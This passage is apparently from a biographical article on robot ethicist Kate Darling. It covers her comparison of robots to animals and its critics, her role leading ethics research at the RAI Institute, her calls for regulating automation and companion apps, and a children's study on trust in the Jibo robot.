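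Darling compares robots to animals to bring to mind possibilities that people miss when they compare robots to humans. She does this in the spirit of her epigraph, a remark by the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, "Animals are good to think with". She does not claim that robots and animals are alike in most respects.

Her first subject is work. People used oxen to plow and pigeons to carry mail because these animals could do things that people could not. A stranger example is the psychologist B. F. Skinner's project, eventually canceled, to guide missiles with pigeons. On Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she joked that this could count as the first autonomous missile system. She would like companies to build robots that likewise add abilities people lack. As a warning, she cites Elon Musk, who tried and failed to fully automate a Tesla factory, then tweeted that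 humans were underrated. She said that a robot, unlike a person, can't deal with a screw that falls on the floor.

She also doubts that robots should usually look human. One common argument for the human shape is that people need it to relate to a robot, but animators can put emotion into a blob. Another is that robots need it to handle stairs, doorknobs and narrow passages. Darling replied that these suit able-bodied people of a certain height, and that rebuilding the world for wheelchairs and strollers would also make room for cheaper robots on wheels.

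Darling's prediction that robots can't take over anyone's whole job was based on how specialized machines were in 2021, and software has become much more general since then. Her recommendation about work doesn't depend on that prediction. She holds that companies and governments choose whether to replace workers or assist them, and that the danger lies in making that choice under what she calls corporate capitalism. An employer might replace people even where assisting them would be better for society. The history of animals is only limited reassurance, because owners decided what oxen were for without consulting farmhands.

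Her second subject is legal responsibility. Some of the oldest surviving laws, written on clay tablets, hold people responsible when an ox wanders into the street and gores someone. Medieval European courts sometimes put animals on trial instead, with defense attorneys and the same procedure they would have used for a human. Modern readers find this absurd, and Darling wants them to find it equally absurd to blame a robot. She had in mind a 2016 proposal by a European Parliament committee, recounted in her InsideHook interview, for a legal status that would have made robots liable for harm in place of their makers. She thought the old rules showed that lawmakers had alternatives to "making the machines into moral agents", though she did not want the law to treat robots exactly like animals.

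The manufacturer of a self-driving car may tell the driver to watch the road all the time, even though the car does 99% of the driving, and then blame the driver when something goes wrong. Darling argued that people who think of the car as a horse will look for a responsible human, and that they should look first at whoever built or trained it.

Her third subject is companionship. In Western societies, she says, keeping a dog purely as a member of the family is a fairly recent habit, and some psychologists once feared that attachment to animals would weaken people's ability to form human relationships. In her view, pets "have taken away nothing", and she expects robots to join people's existing relationships in a similar way. Her main example is PARO, a robot baby seal that responds to touch and makes small sounds. Nursing homes use it with dementia patients where live animals are impractical,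 and she reports that it has calmed distressed patients and lowered blood pressure. She presents it as a replacement for animal therapy and says that using it to replace a nurse would be a mistake, though she concedes that some institutions may do so.

The history of pets is less help with another of Darling's worries, that the company behind a companion robot might exploit its owner. When Sony stopped supporting its AIBO robot dogs, Buddhist temples in Japan held funerals for those that nobody could repair. No company can end a real dog's life by closing a repair service, or charge whatever a grieving owner will pay to keep the service open. This resembles the hold-up problem in Darling's copyright papers, with the owner's affection in place of the publisher's investment. Ings made a similar point about the whole book, noting that robots, unlike animals, are designed by people, who could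 use them to exploit our better nature.

### What the book says about rights

The last third of the book returns to the argument of her 2012 paper, whose subject had since become news. After Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia in October 2017, reporters called Darling to ask whether robots deserved human rights. She considered the grant of citizenship "basically a publicity stunt" and was more interested in why it got so much attention.

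Darling gives one chapter to what philosophers have written about animals and another to what Western societies have done for them. She then returns to the indirect argument, for which Marinetto, who teaches management at Cardiff University and reviewed the book for *Times Higher Education*, finds precedents in Aquinas and Locke as well as Kant. Her reason is that people may feel for robots that have no feelings of their own. She predicts conversations about robot abuse "and maybe even robot rights", but does not demand that legislatures grant such rights. Marinetto called this part of the book "curious but important". A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (2021) found the book useful but its treatment of abuse cursory, since machines might suffer as much at human hands as animals do.

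The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio had already criticized the comparison between robots and animals in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018). They argue that the comparison misleads people about the moral status of robots, about legal liability, and about how treating robots badly affects the way people treat each other. Their main premise is that animals, unlike robots, are sentient and can suffer. They expect this to remain true, and think that talk of a future robot's suffering could only be metaphorical.

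The legal philosopher John Danaher replied on his blog, in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), that this is more assertion than argument. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so people infer them from behavior. If a robot someday behaved in every relevant way like a suffering animal, he argues, there would be no good reason to treat the two differently. Darling agrees that present robots feel nothing, and she does not need to take a side on future ones because her argument starts from how people behave around robots.

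The difference in suffering still weakens her position in one respect. Kicking a dog hurts the dog, so there would be a case against it even if it had no effect on how people treat one another. If kicking a robot had no such effect, the only remaining objections would be the distress of onlookers and damage to property. Johnson and Verdicchio doubt that even cruelty to animals has a strong effect on how people treat one another, since farmers and slaughterhouse workers do not generally become violent toward people. Danaher agrees with them that the animal comparison adds little, because any effect of robot abuse would need its own evidence. He expects that evidence to be hard to get, as it has been for violent video games.

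Johnson and Verdicchio point out that if the evidence did appear, society could restrict how robots are designed instead of how people treat them, for instance by forbidding robots that look too human or display pain. Breeders cannot remove an animal's suffering that way. This objection does apply to Darling's argument, because *Who's Johnny?* had already recommended controlling how robots appear to people. Danaher doubts that design restrictions would work well, since people attribute feelings to almost anything that seems to act on its own. The restrictions would also remove some of the lifelike cues that make a robot like PARO useful, though perhaps not many, because a robotic therapy seal does not have to cry when someone hits it.

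Darling had argued that the law protects the animals people love. Robots pose a further difficulty for this reading of history because, unlike whales, they can be designed to win people's affection. If affection were enough to earn legal protection, companies could obtain it for their own products.

Johnson and Verdicchio are close to Darling on liability. They also want to hold people responsible for what robots do, but they would do so by treating robots as manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable. Animal law usually makes the owner pay, and some scholars have proposed the same for robots. Darling mostly wants the manufacturer to pay, but animals have no manufacturer. The comparison with animals therefore supports her claim that some human should answer for the harm, but product liability is a better guide to which one. Danaher thinks the comparison is still useful against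 someone who believes that a robot's autonomy excuses its maker, because the law has never accepted that excuse from the owner of a runaway horse. Darling used it this way against the European proposal.

### Reaching lawyers and the public

Darling reached legal scholars through We Robot, the conference where she had presented her first robot paper in 2012, and she became one of its senior co-chairs. She wrote a monthly column for general readers in the BBC's *Science Focus* magazine and contributed to Robohub and *IEEE Spectrum*.

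The columns applied the book's arguments to current events, and BBC Science Focus' *Dr Kate Darling* lists their subjects. She welcomed British legislation that would hold the manufacturers of autonomous vehicles, rather than the people inside, responsible for accidents. She faulted the creators of an avatar app for the needlessly sexualized images it produced. She also wrote about software without a body, including therapy chatbots, and was unsure whether the benefits of these chatbots outweighed their risks. In a column on chatbot sentience, she went beyond the indirect argument and wrote that people would need to care for a chatbot that became sentient, and that humans' history with animals "carries a warning".

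## Research on ethics and society at the RAI Institute, 2023 to 2026

On September 26, 2023, what is now the RAI Institute announced that it had hired Darling to lead its study of ethics and societal impact. Her public talks since then have dealt more with employment, corporate incentives and regulation. There is little public information about her team's own research.

### The institute and the appointment

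Hyundai Motor Group (2022) announced the institute on August 12, 2022, under the name Boston Dynamics AI Institute. Hyundai and the robot maker Boston Dynamics planned to invest more than $400 million in it. Hyundai had bought 80% of Boston Dynamics the year before for about $880 million, according to The Robot Report. Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, became the institute's executive director.

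The institute is a research organization separate from Boston Dynamics, which sells robots, including the four-legged Spot. The institute hopes to become the "Bell Labs of Robotics and AI", after the telephone company laboratory where the transistor was invented. Boston Dynamics announced a partnership with the institute to improve its humanoid robot Atlas through reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine learns by trial and error.

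Hyundai had said at the launch that the institute's name might change. It was called The AI Institute by the time it hired Darling, and the Robotics and AI Institute, or RAI Institute, by August 2025. Ethics and policy was one of its four areas of work in 2022, along with robots' intelligence, movement and hardware.

The AI Institute (2023) said that Darling's team would study how people use robots and how robots affect workplaces and infrastructure. The team would run experiments to give others data for decisions about ethics and policy, and would organize talks and workshops. Raibert said the goal was to "maximize the opportunities" of robotics and AI while "minimizing the risks". The announcement did not mention any power for the team to stop a project.

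Darling's biographies disagree about whether she left MIT when she joined the RAI Institute. MIT Technology Review called her a former MIT research scientist in 2023, but *Kate Darling on the future of robotics and AI ethics* (Oitzman, 2023) listed both jobs that October, and her website still did in May 2024. The posts may have overlapped. The Media Lab now lists her as a past member and former research scientist.

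### The team's research

The team was still recruiting in August 2025. In a job advertisement titled *Research Scientist*, the Robotics and AI Institute said that the team chooses its own topics, works on a few projects at a time and publishes only peer-reviewed research. The team also hosts workshops for the whole institute and works with its engineers. Applicants needed at least five years of research experience and a background in social science, or in engineering with considerable experience of social science methods.

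The public record of this work consists mostly of such descriptions and Darling's talks, with no clearly identified paper, survey or experiment by the team. The team may have done work that isn't public. Darling was still building it in May 2024, studies take time, and a rule against publishing anything before peer review keeps early results private. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the team has produced the data that the institute promised in 2023.

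Darling presented her own views in two talks in early 2026. She gave the Wilson Lecture at Duke University on February 5, according to Duke's *The Future of Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), and spoke at Talent Arena, a technology event in Barcelona, on March 3.

### Profit, workers and regulation

In Barcelona, Darling argued that the future of automation in the United States depends more on how policymakers regulate companies' use of robots than on what robots can do. Companies "are rewarded for profit" and for being first to market, but not for decisions that support people, she said in remarks reported in Nextgov's *Robotics ethicist calls for stronger US guardrails as automation accelerates*. A company therefore has reason to buy a robot that saves it money, whatever happens to the worker. The government decides whether that worker gets retraining or other support, and Darling thought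 the United States offered too little for the coming change.

An example with invented numbers shows how a profitable decision can be bad overall. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces a worker who earned $60,000, so the company gains $10,000 a year. The worker is unemployed for a year and then finds a job that pays $50,000. In the first year, the worker loses $60,000, which leaves the worker and the company $50,000 worse off combined. After that, the gain and the loss cancel out. A $15,000 course that got the worker into the new job six months sooner would be worth buying, because it would add $25,000 in wages. But the company has no reason to pay for it, and someone who has just lost a job may not be able to.

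Darling rejected the objection that regulation slows innovation, and said that it steers innovation toward supporting people. She described Europe's rules as an experiment that other countries are watching. Whether she is right about regulation depends on the rule. A tax that paid for retraining would leave companies free to develop any robot they liked, whereas a long approval process might keep a small manufacturer out of the market. Darling had raised a similar concern in 2012, that laws to protect robots could discourage research.

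Darling had argued in her copyright papers that publishers pay authors less at the start if the law lets authors take their rights back later. Her argument suggests another difficulty, because an employer that expects to pay heavily for replacing workers may similarly hire fewer of them. That is a reason to prefer public support for displaced workers over penalties for dismissing people.

Darling also had little faith in corporate ethics boards. She said that companies follow a board's advice only when it doesn't conflict with profit. She would rather put social scientists on engineering teams from the start, as the Toyota Research Institute does.

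The main advantage of having social scientists on the engineering team is timing. They can point out that a delivery robot would block a wheelchair while the engineers are still choosing its width, whereas someone who first sees the robot shortly before its launch can do little more than suggest a warning label. But these social scientists have the same employer as the engineers. If profit leads companies to ignore their ethics boards, it will also lead them to overrule their social scientists when the advice is expensive to follow. Darling's reasoning supports regulation for those cases. At Duke, she said that no standards require designers to consider the effects of giving a robot eyes, a name or a voice.

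### The moral crumple zone

Darling had already objected to carmakers blaming the driver when a self-driving car fails. In Barcelona she called this problem the "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to the machine takes the blame, which protects the organization whose design or management decisions led to the failure.

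Her example was a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. Darling said the driver had taken much of the blame, while broader failures in the organization received less scrutiny.

A safety driver's job is difficult because the car may need no help for hours and then need it within seconds. People are bad at staying attentive that long when nothing happens. The company knows this when it decides how long shifts last, whether a second person rides in the car, and whether the car checks that the driver is watching the road. A driver who looks away may still be at fault, but the managers who made one person's attention the last safeguard may be at fault too.

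The concept is a useful reminder to look beyond the nearest person, but it does not show how a court should divide responsibility among a driver, an engineer and a manager. If too many people share the blame, each may bear very little of it. In her own broad conclusion, Darling wanted to hold "people and organizations accountable and not the machines themselves".

### Companion apps and children's trust in robots

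Darling made her strongest case for regulation at Duke, speaking about apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. She said it was "really dangerous and problematic" that users think they are in a relationship with the AI agent. According to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, she described apps that had used emotional cues to sell paid upgrades, and users who suffered real distress when the features disappeared. She argued that current laws were not designed for products that act like friends while quietly collecting data, and that only regulation could help because "No one else has an incentive to do anything."

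A rival app could attract customers by promising never to exploit them, but competition works poorly here because someone who has confided in one companion for a year can't move the relationship to another company. The distress over lost features is also a problem for regulators, since a law that forces an app to remove a manipulative feature may hurt the users who are most attached to it. Rules would do less harm if they applied before people formed the attachment, or if they gave existing users time to adjust.

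Some of the students who met Darling at Duke shared her concern about attachment. Taylor Reasin, who helps run a student technology club, had worried that comparing robots to animals would encourage people to treat machines as pets and drift away from human company. Darling told the students she envisioned a different kind of companion that could improve people's lives, work and even morals. She mentioned an Alexa feature that encourages children to say "please". Like her indirect argument for protecting robots, this example relies on the unproven assumption that how people treat machines affects how they treat each other.

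Teaching people how robots work would be gentler than regulation, but it may do little to protect them from manipulation. Darling told the Duke audience about a study in which teaching children about robots did little to change how much they trusted one. Only lessons on ethics and society had made "a slight difference". Duke did not name the study, but it was very probably the one that DiPaola (2021) describes in an MIT master's thesis, *How does my robot know who I am?* The result matches, and Darling was one of the thesis's readers. The MIT Media Lab's *Impact of Education on Child-Robot Relationships* also lists her among the project's members. The study therefore dates from her time at MIT and is not her institute team's work.

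DiPaola lent Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, to 75 fourth and fifth graders in Massachusetts and Rhode Island for about two months in early 2021. One group had no lessons. A second learned to program conversations for Jibo. A third learned how social robots see, talk and recognize emotions, and discussed bias, privacy and persuasion. The fourth had a shorter version of both courses. Classes met on Zoom for 90 minutes a week for six weeks.

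To measure closeness, DiPaola showed the children pairs of circles that overlapped more and more, and asked which pair best represented them and Jibo. The scale ran from 1 to 7. These were the average answers:

| Group | Children | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 18 | 4.38 | 3.94 | 4.75 |
| Programming | 19 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 4.06 |
| Technology and society | 19 | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.28 |
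| Both courses | 19 | 4.53 | 4.59 | 4.53 |

DiPaola had expected the children who programmed Jibo to feel less connected to it, but the groups did not differ significantly at any stage. The only significant change within a group was that children who took just the course on technology and society felt closer to Jibo by the middle of the study. One child explained not feeling closer by saying, "I don't really know Jibo's backstory. I mean, he doesn't either, apparently." The lessons also made no significant difference to how often children used the robot or how lifelike and likable they found it. The children who took classes did learn something, as all three of their groups improved on a quiz about what Jibo could do, while the group without lessons did not.

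The exception was trust, which the children rated at the end on a scale from untrustworthy to trustworthy. Those who had studied technology and society, with or without programming, rated Jibo significantly lower than the rest did (p = 0.028). DiPaola had predicted this, which makes it more convincing than an unpredicted difference on one of many measures. But the children rated trust only once, so the groups may have differed from the start. Assignment was also not fully random, because children who couldn't or didn't want to attend the classes went into the group without lessons. It is also unclear whether the children doubted Jibo's honesty, its reliability or something else.

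According to Duke's summary of Darling's remarks, teaching children about the incentives behind social robots mattered more than explaining the mechanics. The study can't fully separate the two, because the course on technology and society included a good deal of mechanics and the programming course had a session on ethics.

The result on closeness matters more for companion apps. Children who knew that people had programmed Jibo to seem friendly felt about as close to it as the other children did. If adults react similarly, a warning label won't do much to prevent attachment, which supports Darling's preference for rules that bind companies. Lower trust might still protect people in other ways, for example by making them more careful about what they reveal or buy. The study did not test that, and nobody tried to sell the children anything. Those who trusted Jibo less used it just as often.

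### Industry funding

Darling's argument about profit also applies to her own employer. Hyundai and Boston Dynamics paid to set up the institute, and Boston Dynamics makes money when companies buy robots. The institute is helping to develop a humanoid, although Darling has long doubted that most robots should look human. She leads an ethics team in an organization that depends on corporate money, but she says companies ignore ethical advice when it costs them.

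The team has some protection from pressure by funders. The institute says the team picks its own topics, and peer reviewers can catch weak methods. But reviewers can't tell when researchers have avoided a question because it might embarrass a funder, or when nobody submitted an unwelcome result. Raibert promised "sustained funding" in 2022, which should reduce the pressure to help sell a product. However, The Robot Report described the $400 million as an initial investment, and an institute that will need more money later has reason to keep its funders happy.

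Darling's recent talks don't suggest that the job has made her timid. She called for stronger regulation in the United States and told her Barcelona audience to vote for politicians who care about workers. Such politicians might well make robots more expensive to deploy. But her reported examples of corporate failure were Uber and companion apps, which have little to do with her funders. At Duke, she showed videos of Boston Dynamics' Spot to illustrate how readily people see a moving machine as alive.

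Darling was already familiar with industry funding, since the Media Lab also relies on corporate members. She had also raised the question of when to stay and when to leave in 2019, over the lab's ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a far graver matter. Her website links to a disclosure statement, which helps readers allow for a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. A better test of the team's independence would be whether it could publish a finding that hurt its funders, for instance that robots had left workers at a Hyundai factory worse off.
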